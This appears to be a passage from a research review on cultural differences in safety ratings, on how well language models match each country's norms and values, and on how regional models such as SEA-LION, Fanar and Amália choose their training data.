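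The researchers also asked whether culture changes the effect of age or gender on ratings. They found evidence of this only in D3CODE, the largest dataset and the only one with raters balanced by age and gender within each zone. Women in the English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive. The difference in the Confucian zone may partly reflect nationality, because Chinese raters gave unusually low scores and made up most of the East Asian women in the sample, while many of the men were Japanese.

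### Most disagreement lies within regions

A reduction of 5% leaves 95% of the variance between raters unexplained. That figure also depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset. Without it, the average for zones alone falls to 3.2%. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged a different set of images, so the difference may come from the images rather than the raters.

In the D3CODE estimates, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 than those in the English-speaking zone, and raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. The widest gap between zones was therefore about half a point. The standard deviation among raters in the same zone was larger, at about 0.64 points, so a rater's zone is a weak predictor of how strict they will be.

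The model could understate the influence of culture, because it assumes that a zone raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount. If people in one zone are stricter about blasphemy but more relaxed about swearing, the two differences may cancel out in the zone's average. They then become part of εᵢⱼ, whose variance in D3CODE was more than twice that of uᵢ.

Other results from the same raters suggest that region does not have a large effect on judgements of offence. Davani and colleagues measured how much people agreed when rating the same comments, with 0 again meaning chance and 1 complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from one region and everyone else. North Americans and sub-Saharan Africans agreed noticeably more with their own region than with outsiders, but raters from the Sinosphere did not.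 Most disagreement about offence is therefore within regions, so a label based on a region's majority view still conflicts with the judgement of many people there. This makes it harder to decide whose judgement a regional model should follow.

### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Small average differences can still change the label of a borderline item. To find out how often this happens, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, each combining traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. They looked for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would find unsafe. If a dataset left out that quadrant, such an item would be labelled "safe".

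The calculation has to allow for small numbers of raters. Let θ be the share of all people in a quadrant who would call the item unsafe. Before seeing any ratings, the researchers treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If k of n raters then say "unsafe", the probabilities for θ follow the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). From this they calculate H, the probability that θ is above one half, for each quadrant. The cultural sensitivity score of an item for quadrant q is

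S(q) = H(q) × the product of (1 − H(r)) over every other quadrant r.

The score for quadrant q estimates the probability that a majority of raters in q find the item unsafe while majorities in all the other quadrants find it safe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5 for one quadrant. The calculation includes a quadrant only if at least three of its raters judged the item. Where the data allowed, the researchers also required that these raters not all be of the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

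In the example with two regions, five of the six raters from B objected, which gives H(B) = 0.94. Four of the 24 from A objected, so H(A) is about 0.0005. The score for region B is 0.94 × 0.9995, or about 0.94, so the comment clearly counts as sensitive. D3CODE has a similar case, a comment about how many more decades the Catholic Church will take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

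On average across six datasets, 10.5% of items were culturally sensitive. The next table covers the four datasets with enough items for a useful estimate and shows the share of all items that each quadrant objected to. A dash means the dataset had no usable ratings from that quadrant.

| Dataset | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression | Total |
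|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 2.3% | – | 10.8% | – | 13.1% |
| D3CODE | 2.8% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 2.1% | 5.9% | – | 3.1% | 11.1% |

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that datasets without cultural diversity would wrongly label roughly 10% of items as safe. That total is the sum of the errors from leaving out each quadrant in turn. A developer who left out only the traditional, survival quadrant would mislabel 6.5% of the D3CODE items, and one who left out only the secular, survival quadrant would mislabel 0.3%. But a developer who recruited from a single quadrant would also miss items that raters in two or three of the other quadrants find unsafe, and the total does not include those items.

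The estimate also depends on the threshold. The average falls from 10.5% to 3.4% if the score must exceed 0.7, and to 0.4% if it must exceed 0.9. For most ratings on a scale, the researchers counted anything above "completely safe" as a vote for "unsafe", which makes objections more common.

Some items were probably flagged by chance. If 40% of people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, and three raters from each quadrant judge it, the score would still exceed 0.5 about 21% of the time, even though the quadrants do not differ. Larger groups of raters reduce this risk, except for items on which both quadrants are almost evenly split. Researchers could measure the risk by calculating the score for random groups of raters, as Lee and colleagues did for agreement between countries. Until they do, 10% is best treated as a rough upper estimate for datasets like these that leave out one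 quadrant.

### Language models as substitutes for raters

Recruiting raters from every region is expensive, so developers would like language models to predict their answers. Early results were discouraging. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API, a toxicity filter for online comments, agreed most with Latin American and Arab raters and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the American labels for 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones for 74.7%, and that naming the country in the question did not help. Newer systems have since replaced these, so their leanings are weak evidence of how current ones lean.

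Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four other models could predict if a majority in each quadrant would find an item unsafe. They took 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE and set aside about a fifth of them for the test. They trained two small open models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on part of the human ratings. They gave the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, only a description of the values in each quadrant and told them to answer as a rater from there would.

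The researchers measured the predictions with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe items a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p / (p + 1), where p is the share of unsafe items, or 0.67 if half of them are unsafe. The models beat this baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, they did no better than the baseline for the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant.

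These results are evidence against replacing raters with small models, but not necessarily with large ones. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash are small models in their families, and both ran at low reasoning effort. The small number of raters also limits the accuracy any model can reach. When a quadrant's verdict comes from three or four people, even a perfect model of local opinion would often fail to predict it.

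The researchers also trained DeBERTa and Gemma on an easier task, picking out the items that people from different quadrants should rate. The models had to separate the 485 culturally sensitive items in D3CODE from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive", and only Gemma's advantage was statistically significant. Models trained on D3CODE failed to recognise sensitive items in CREHate and DICES-990. A developer who wanted to save money by using such a model would therefore first have to pay people from several quadrants to rate hundreds of items of the same kind.

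## How well models reproduce each society's norms and values

Surveys of norms and values cover more societies than the studies of offensive comments do, and their respondents all answer the same questions, so researchers have used them to test language models. These tests measure how closely a model's answers match those of people in a country, and whether naming the country or using its language makes the match closer.

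### From a survey answer to a score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. A country's answer is the share of respondents who chose each option. On this question, 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a probability, so its answer is the probability it gives each option. The model in this study, from the company Anthropic, gave the economy a probability of 1.35%.

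To compare a model's distribution P with a country's distribution Q, the researchers first take the average of the two, M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i) / M(i)),

where i runs over the answer options. It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues used its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and defined similarity as one minus the distance. If everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy, the model's similarity to Americans on this question is 0.55 and its similarity to Russians 0.22. The benchmark averages such scores over all questions.

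*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the divergence itself rather than its square root. The same answers would score 0.79 and 0.40 on its scale, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

Both versions ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" scores as badly as one that answers "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance takes order into account by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-point scale, "agree" is a third of the scale away from "strongly agree". For options without an order, researchers can use the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions match.

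Some tests, such as *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), don't use survey data. Its dataset contains 699 statements on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy from governments, news agencies and civil rights groups in nine national contexts. Native speakers chose the statements in five languages. Models differed most over immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare, and they refused to answer more often in English. Because the dataset has no human answers for comparison, it cannot show which model's answers are closest to those of the people of any country.

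### Naming the country or using its language

Without further instructions, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not change this. Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer moved its answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave that option a probability of 73.9%.

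Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to those of local people, compared with asking the question in plain English. On their scale, 1 is the largest possible distance, and a negative number means that the prompt moved the model's answers further from local people's.

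| Model | Local language only | "The user is from Egypt" | "Answer as an Egyptian" | "Predict an Egyptian's answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone barely helped, and for three of the four models it made the match slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that named the country. Even so, the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and local people's fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. It could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave one answer per question and people in a country rarely all agree. The gains came mostly from questions about religion, gender roles and work, while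 questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult.

These results suggest that some models contain more information about local opinion than their answers show. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a chatbot should use that information when a user merely mentions living in Egypt.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested models on more ordinary conduct. They used a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing or kissing, in one of ten situations, such as a party or a restaurant. They asked four models, in English, to estimate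 the average rating that people from each society would give, and repeated every request five times.

Suppose that three societies give singing in a restaurant average ratings of −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has the order right but shows only half the variation. One that estimates +0.5, 0 and −0.5 shows the same amount of variation in the wrong order. Eriksson and colleagues measured the two errors separately:

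- Compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar.
- The cross-cultural correlation, r, measures whether the model knows which societies accept a behaviour more than others. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

They calculated both for each of the 150 scenarios and then averaged the results. They also report the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimate and survey in points on the rating scale.

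| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural r | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models showed less than half the variation between societies that the survey found. Part of the survey's variation is noise, since a typical average is based on only 54 ratings, but correcting for this raised the ratio of the models' variation to the survey's only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The ratio also stayed below 1 when the researchers reworded the question or used a scale from 0 to 100. Within a single society, the models ranked the scenarios well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They seem to reproduce what most people everywhere find appropriate, but not the differences between societies.

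Making the models' estimates vary more would not make them more accurate. Squared error is smallest when estimates vary r times as much as the real values, where r is the correlation between the two. Here r was between 0.23 and 0.33, and the estimates already varied more than that level of accuracy justified. The weak correlation is therefore a more basic problem than compression. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out.

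The models did better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models had higher correlations for behaviours that survey participants tended to call vulgar. People may write more about how cultures differ over kissing in public than over reading a newspaper there, which would give models more to learn from. This explanation is provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

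In the study of everyday norms, errors were smaller for more developed societies. Jian and colleagues likewise found, across 59 countries, that models reproduce people's values more accurately in richer and technologically more advanced countries. But in the everyday norms study, most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it, once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary between scenarios. Models may therefore do better on developed societies because those societies are easier to predict, rather than because more text comes from them.

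When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when these default ratings were compared with people's actual ratings in the 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. A model's default ratings can therefore be closer to its estimates for Americans than to Americans' actual ratings.

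The survey also has weaknesses, since about 70% of participants were students and none of the samples was nationally representative. The sampling probably does not explain the poor correlations. In 54 societies with enough students, students' averages were almost identical to those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Whether local languages add accurate variation

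Since people had answered the survey in local languages, Eriksson and colleagues also tried prompts in those languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | r, English | r, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

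Using local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, but the average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points. The added variation need not reflect norms. If a model gives higher ratings in German than in Turkish, its ratings for Germany and Turkey will move apart even when it has no more information about either country's norms.

To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. They then measured how much a model's estimate for a society rose when the real rating was one point further above the average. A model that fully recovered the differences would score 1. Asking about each country in its own language instead of English roughly doubled the variation in Claude's estimates, but its score only rose from 0.40 to 0.41. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.21 to 0.36 and Gemini from 0.48 to 0.53, while GPT-5 fell from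 0.35 to 0.28. None of these changes was clearly larger than its standard error, so all could be due to chance.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner test because people in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain the difference between their ratings. No model reproduced that difference, in English or in Arabic. A developer who relies on the user's language to bring out local norms would therefore give Algerians and Saudis much the same answers.

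### Generic norms and hidden stereotypes

People do not always behave as they say they would in surveys, and a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to how it judges a real situation. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) therefore used stories in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* They took 20 film plots from each of four countries (China, India, Iran and the United States) and asked people from those countries to write down norms the plots brought to mind, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". GPT-4o did the same, sometimes with an instruction to answer as someone from the relevant country. Five other people from that country then rated each norm on how accurate it was, how specific it was to their culture, and whether it reinforced a stereotype.

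GPT-4o's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, with average ratings of at least 3.8 out of 5. People did significantly better only for China, by 0.2 points. But the model's norms were less specific to the culture, and naming the country did not change this. A norm such as disapproval of adultery would be rated highly for accuracy in all four countries, so a high rating does not require knowledge of how the countries differ.

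The researchers then reversed the task and asked the model how strongly someone from each country would agree with a norm. Chinese participants agreed moderately that "It is bad to work all of the time". The model strongly agreed by default but mostly disagreed when answering as a Chinese person. It also predicted that a Chinese person would probably be neutral about whether it is unethical to lie for one's own benefit, and that people elsewhere would disapprove more strongly. The model can therefore produce a stereotype when asked to answer as someone of a particular nationality, even if it avoids writing one unprompted. These examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers looked for it among 338 norms chosen for being stereotypical.

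Compression and stereotyping may have the same cause, even though they look like opposite errors. English text contains much about overwork in China or conservative morals in Russia, and little about whether Algerians mind someone singing in a restaurant. A model that learned from such text would exaggerate the well-known differences and miss the ordinary ones. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring both errors on the same set of norms.

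Liu and colleagues also conclude that the model agrees most with American norms. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between its default ratings and those it gave when answering as a person from a named country was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. These figures compare the model with its own impressions of four nationalities. They are weak evidence about its agreement with real Americans, given how little the default ratings of later models resembled American participants' ratings. Many of the human participants also lived in English-speaking countries, so their judgements may differ from those of people living in their home countries.

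### American and Chinese models on 281 statements

If models absorb values from their developers' surroundings, American and Chinese models should differ in the same ways that American and Chinese people do. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), using 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) to weigh the arguments and then agree or disagree with each statement, in English and in Chinese.

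The researchers measured the values expressed in the answers using the six dimensions on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared countries. One of these, power distance, is how far people accept unequal power. Agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned" counts towards low power distance, and disagreeing counts equally towards high power distance. Each answer scores between −2 and +2 on every dimension relevant to the statement.

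On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two populations. For instance, the American models' answers supported a ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese models' answers did not. But this comparison includes only statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers, which exaggerates the difference between them. The averages over all relevant statements, with each model answering in its home language, give a different impression.

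| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, two models from the same country differ by more than the American and Chinese averages do. DeepSeek is the clearest exception to the expected pattern. It scores lower than GPT-4.1 on acceptance of unequal power and highest of the four models on indulgence, although Hofstede's scores rate China as hierarchical and restrained. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may reflect a socialist rather than a Confucian side of Chinese culture, or that its developer had international users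 in mind. With only two models per country, differences between companies could easily be mistaken for differences between countries.

Changing the language made a significant difference in only four of 24 comparisons, two for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek. The researchers interpret this as the models failing to adapt to users. However, they translated the statements into Chinese with Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations. The four models also linked each statement to a dimension themselves, though four human judges confirmed about 95% of the links they checked.

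### When "yes" is a habit

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to values, such as the wording of the prompt. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that survey answers from random samples of people from the same country correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. Models' answers to differently worded versions of the same prompt were less consistent than that, even in English.

Some of this inconsistency follows a pattern. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how eight models would vote on real Swiss ballot proposals in Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 97.9% of the proposals. Mistral answered "yes" to 17% in German and to 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as "no" would lower the 82% to about 48%. Grok answered "yes" to between 6%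 and 17%, while most models did so about half the time. Grok's low rate may reflect a bias against change or just a tendency to answer "no".

Huang and colleagues designed their study of eight models in six languages to separate these possibilities. They asked the models about the act in each of up to 105 short stories, using opposite wordings such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" They also varied the form of the question and the kind of answer: a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

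Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether an act was wrong, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it was right. Its judgement is the average of the two, which is to condemn the act 70% of the time. Its answering habit is half the difference, (60 − 80) / 2, or a lean of 10 percentage points towards "no". A researcher who used only one wording would report either 60% or 80%, depending on the wording.

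Huang and colleagues found something close to this example. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 points on average. The lean ranged from 5 points for two OpenAI models to 19 for Qwen, and its size depended on the combination of model and language. Two models with the same moral views could therefore appear to differ by 14 points if a test used only the question "Was it wrong?"

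Negative questions cause more trouble because the "yes" or "no" that opens a model's answer often conflicts with the rest of the sentence. Even within English, the meaning of "yes" depends on how the question is phrased. A "yes" to "Don't you think it was wrong?" almost always meant "I think it was wrong", but a "yes" to "Do you not agree with what he did?" usually meant "I do not agree".

For plain questions, however, the opening yes or no gave almost the same ranking of the stories as free sentences did, with a typical correlation of 0.92. The habit therefore distorts how severe a model's judgements seem more than which acts it rates as worse.

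It also affects the other studies unequally. Eriksson and colleagues asked for numbers, so a preference for "no" cannot explain compression, although the crossed languages revealed a similar problem with rating scales. Jian and colleagues used the probabilities of answer letters. Huang and colleagues found letters reliable for ranking stories, apart from a bias of about 5 points towards the second option. The comparison of American and Chinese models is the most vulnerable, because it worded each statement in only one direction and counted every "disagree" as the opposite value. If a model tends to disagree, its scores would depend partly on how the statements were worded.

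Huang and colleagues also found that one model's judgements in two languages were usually more alike than two models' judgements in the same language. The same model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two models in one language. The difference disappeared for clear wrongs, which all the models condemned.

The pattern was stronger after the researchers subtracted the average judgement of all the models in each language. Of the 48 combinations of model and language, 39 were then most similar to the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences instead of letters, the number fell to 15. But the subtraction also removes any judgement that all the models share in a language such as Japanese, and the influence of Japanese text would appear in those shared judgements. The correlations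 without the subtraction are a fairer comparison, and they show a smaller advantage.

A model that judges the stories similarly in Japanese and German may or may not be right for either country. Most of the stories came from an English collection, and the only human ratings available for them are in English. If Japanese and German speakers also judge the stories similarly, a consistent model could match both. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in all six languages to judge the same stories.

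## How training data are chosen for a regional model

Naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers only part of the way toward local opinion, and using the local language often moves them less. Developers who want a larger shift have to change the training data. Most of them continue pretraining an existing model, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reviews studies that found this approach can still produce a strong model in the target language.

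Three regional projects released models made this way in 2026. GPT-OSS Swallow, a Japanese model, comes from two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo and from AIST, a national research institute (project website, Swallow LLM, 2026). *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest models for Southeast Asia from AI Singapore, a national programme. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar, an Arabic model. The table compares the three projects' main choices. The details for Swallow come from a project summary by ABCI, a Japanese computing centre, and from slides by AIST. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

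| | Swallow | SEA-LION v4.8 | Fanar 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Gemma 3 (Google) |
| Tokens in continued pretraining | 400 billion | 150 billion for the smaller model, 33.5 billion for the larger | About 166 billion over three runs |
| Example requests and answers | Conversations, science and maths, with written-out reasoning | AI Singapore's own collection, in equal parts for each language | About 4 million, mostly selected or written by other models |
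| Signal in the last stage | Whether a maths answer is correct | How a larger NVIDIA model would have continued the answer | 280,000 preference pairs |

### The starting model

All three projects inherited the judgements of an American model. Gemma had learned from trillions of tokens before the Qatari team added its own text. The team also kept each adjustment to the weights small, because large ones can erase what a model has learned. Small adjustments help preserve Gemma's English and general knowledge, and probably its original judgements too.

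A model can reproduce material that its developers left out of the new training text. Abbas and colleagues excluded verses of the Quran from their training data, but the model still quoted verses in real conversations, presumably because it had learned them from Gemma's original text. For a believer, a misquoted verse is both false and offensive, and the team thought they needed to check the output as well as choose the data. They then trained the model to put markers around any verse so that a separate program could check the wording.

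### Sources and filters

Developers have to decide which pages count as local. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes an earlier version of the Southeast Asian model, whose developers chose pages by language. They ran a language classifier over Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept pages in ten languages, including Malay, Thai and Tamil. This method is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish between regions that share a language. Most Tamil speakers live in India and Sri Lanka, so Tamil pages chosen this way may teach a model more about what people find acceptable in Chennai than in Singapore.

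Portugal has the same problem with Brazil, whose variety of Portuguese is far more common online. Portugal's national model, Amália, came out in July 2026, as Jungco (2026) reported in *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*. According to *AMALIA Technical Report* by Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), the developers took 195 terabytes of pages from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and first removed every address ending in ".br" to reduce the amount of Brazilian Portuguese. They also removed sites listed as having sexual or other sensitive content, personal data such as email addresses, duplicates, and pages that a quality classifier rated low. The remaining 5.8 billion tokens made up only about 5% of the text in the last phase of pretraining.

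Simplício and colleagues removed Brazilian sites to change the model's language, but this also removed text that expresses Brazilian beliefs. Pages from Brazil are probably why models mention Alberto Santos-Dumont's claim to have invented the aeroplane more often in Portuguese, so a model trained on fewer of them might mention him less. The effect is probably small for Amália, because its starting model, EuroLLM, had already learned from other Portuguese text.

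Quality filters also favour some kinds of writing over others. The Qatari team trained a small model on Arabic Wikipedia and measured how well the model predicted each document. They discarded documents it predicted very badly, which are often garbled, and those it predicted too easily, which tend to be very simple. A second filter selected for educational content and removed about a fifth of what remained, including advertisements and adult material.

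These filters help a model learn facts, but they may remove evidence of what people find rude or shameful. People argue about this in forums and comments, often in dialect, and such text does not resemble an encyclopedia or a textbook. Abbas and colleagues collected dialect writing, poetry and literature as well as news, but they do not report how much of each passed the filters, so the size of any loss is unknown.

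Ukraine is choosing the training data for its national model, Syaivo, by institution. Syaivo will be an adapted version of Gemma, and the government plans to open it to the public in January 2027. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that the team is collecting material from about 90 state bodies, research institutes, universities and media organisations. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes of historical documents, official acts and scholarly works. Some of this material still has to be digitised from paper, and InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) describes an appeal for volunteers to compare the scanned pages with the text that software has extracted from them.

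The volunteers check that the text matches the page, but they don't check whether the page is accurate. Training data from a state's archives, universities and news media will mostly contain that state's account of its borders and history. In earlier research, 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government were enough to change Llama 2's answers, which gives some idea of how strongly such data could affect a model. Ukrainian archives are far more varied than scripted news, however. A panel of more than 70 experts is also assessing Syaivo's answers on language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science.

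### The mix of languages

Developers rarely train on local text alone, because the model would lose some of its skill in English, mathematics and programming. They decide how much of each kind of data to include. The earlier SEA-LION model used 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. Sailor 2, another Southeast Asian model, was trained on 400 billion tokens in 13 local languages and 100 billion in English, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). Two of Fanar's three training runs used about 45% Arabic, 45% English and 10% code.

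When languages differ greatly in how much text they have, developers often calculate the shares with a formula:

share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … )

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens available in language i, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. Each language gets a share proportional to its text if α is 1, and an equal share if α is 0. Values in between give smaller languages more than their proportional share, but still less than larger languages get.

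Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 10 billion of Thai, so Thai is about 1% of the collection. With α at 0.3, English gets a weight of 1,000^0.3, or about 7.94, and Thai gets 10^0.3, or about 2.00. Thai's share of the training data is then 2.00 / (7.94 + 2.00), or about 20%. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, about 100 billion must be Thai. Since the developer has only 10 billion, the model trains on the Thai text about ten times.

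| α | Thai share | Thai tokens in the run | Passes over the Thai text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 billion | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 19 billion | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 45 billion | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 100 billion | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 250 billion | 25 |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as using new text, but that further passes helped less and less until they added practically nothing. By that estimate, the last few of the ten Thai passes would be a poor use of computing time. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise a passage, and the model may then reproduce its wording when it should generate a new answer.

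Repetition also affects the judgements a model learns. If most of the available Thai text about a disputed temple takes the Thai side, and the formula repeats that text ten times, the model is trained on that side ten times as often without any other Thai opinion being added. Any mistakes in the text are repeated too. A developer who wants a wider range of local judgements therefore has to find more sources, because a lower α only repeats the existing ones more often.

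The formula also depends on how a program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens. SEA-LION v4.8 kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's previous one did. A billion tokens of Tamil therefore contain about a fifth as much writing as before. A language can have a high token count but contribute few documents, and so few opinions.

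Developers can also set the shares by hand. For SEA-LION v4.8, AI Singapore gave its collections of Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese instructions a weight of 10 each, so that they would appear often in training. Sets of mathematics, code and reasoning got 2.5 each. Khmer and Lao were included only as parallel text, which pairs each passage with its English translation, at a weight of 2. *SEA-LION-v4.8* acknowledges that the mixture had no dedicated Filipino text, so any improvement in Filipino at this stage must come from what the model learned in other languages. This transfer may work for grammar and general knowledge, but Indonesian text is a doubtful guide to what Filipinos find offensive.

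The earlier SEA-LION team chose its mixture by comparing small trial runs of 10 billion tokens each, and the Qatari team tested its mixtures on a smaller version of Gemma. Such trials are a sensible way to save money, but they can only find the best mixture for whatever the developers measure. Most available tests measure knowledge and language skill, so the mixture that scores best may not be the one that most closely matches local opinion.

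### Native, translated and machine-written text

Arabic makes up only about 0.5% of the web, although more than 400 million people speak it. When there isn't enough local text, developers translate text from other languages or have a model write new text. A model can learn the language from this text, but the judgements in it come from outside the region.

| Kind of text | Judgements it preserves | Judgements it can import |
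|---|---|---|
| Native, written by local people | Local beliefs, manners and taboos | The bias of whoever publishes most, such as state media |
| Translated | The facts and reasoning of the original | Foreign ideas of what is polite, offensive or settled |
| Machine-written | Those in the source text or instructions, if the model follows them | The habits of the model that wrote it |

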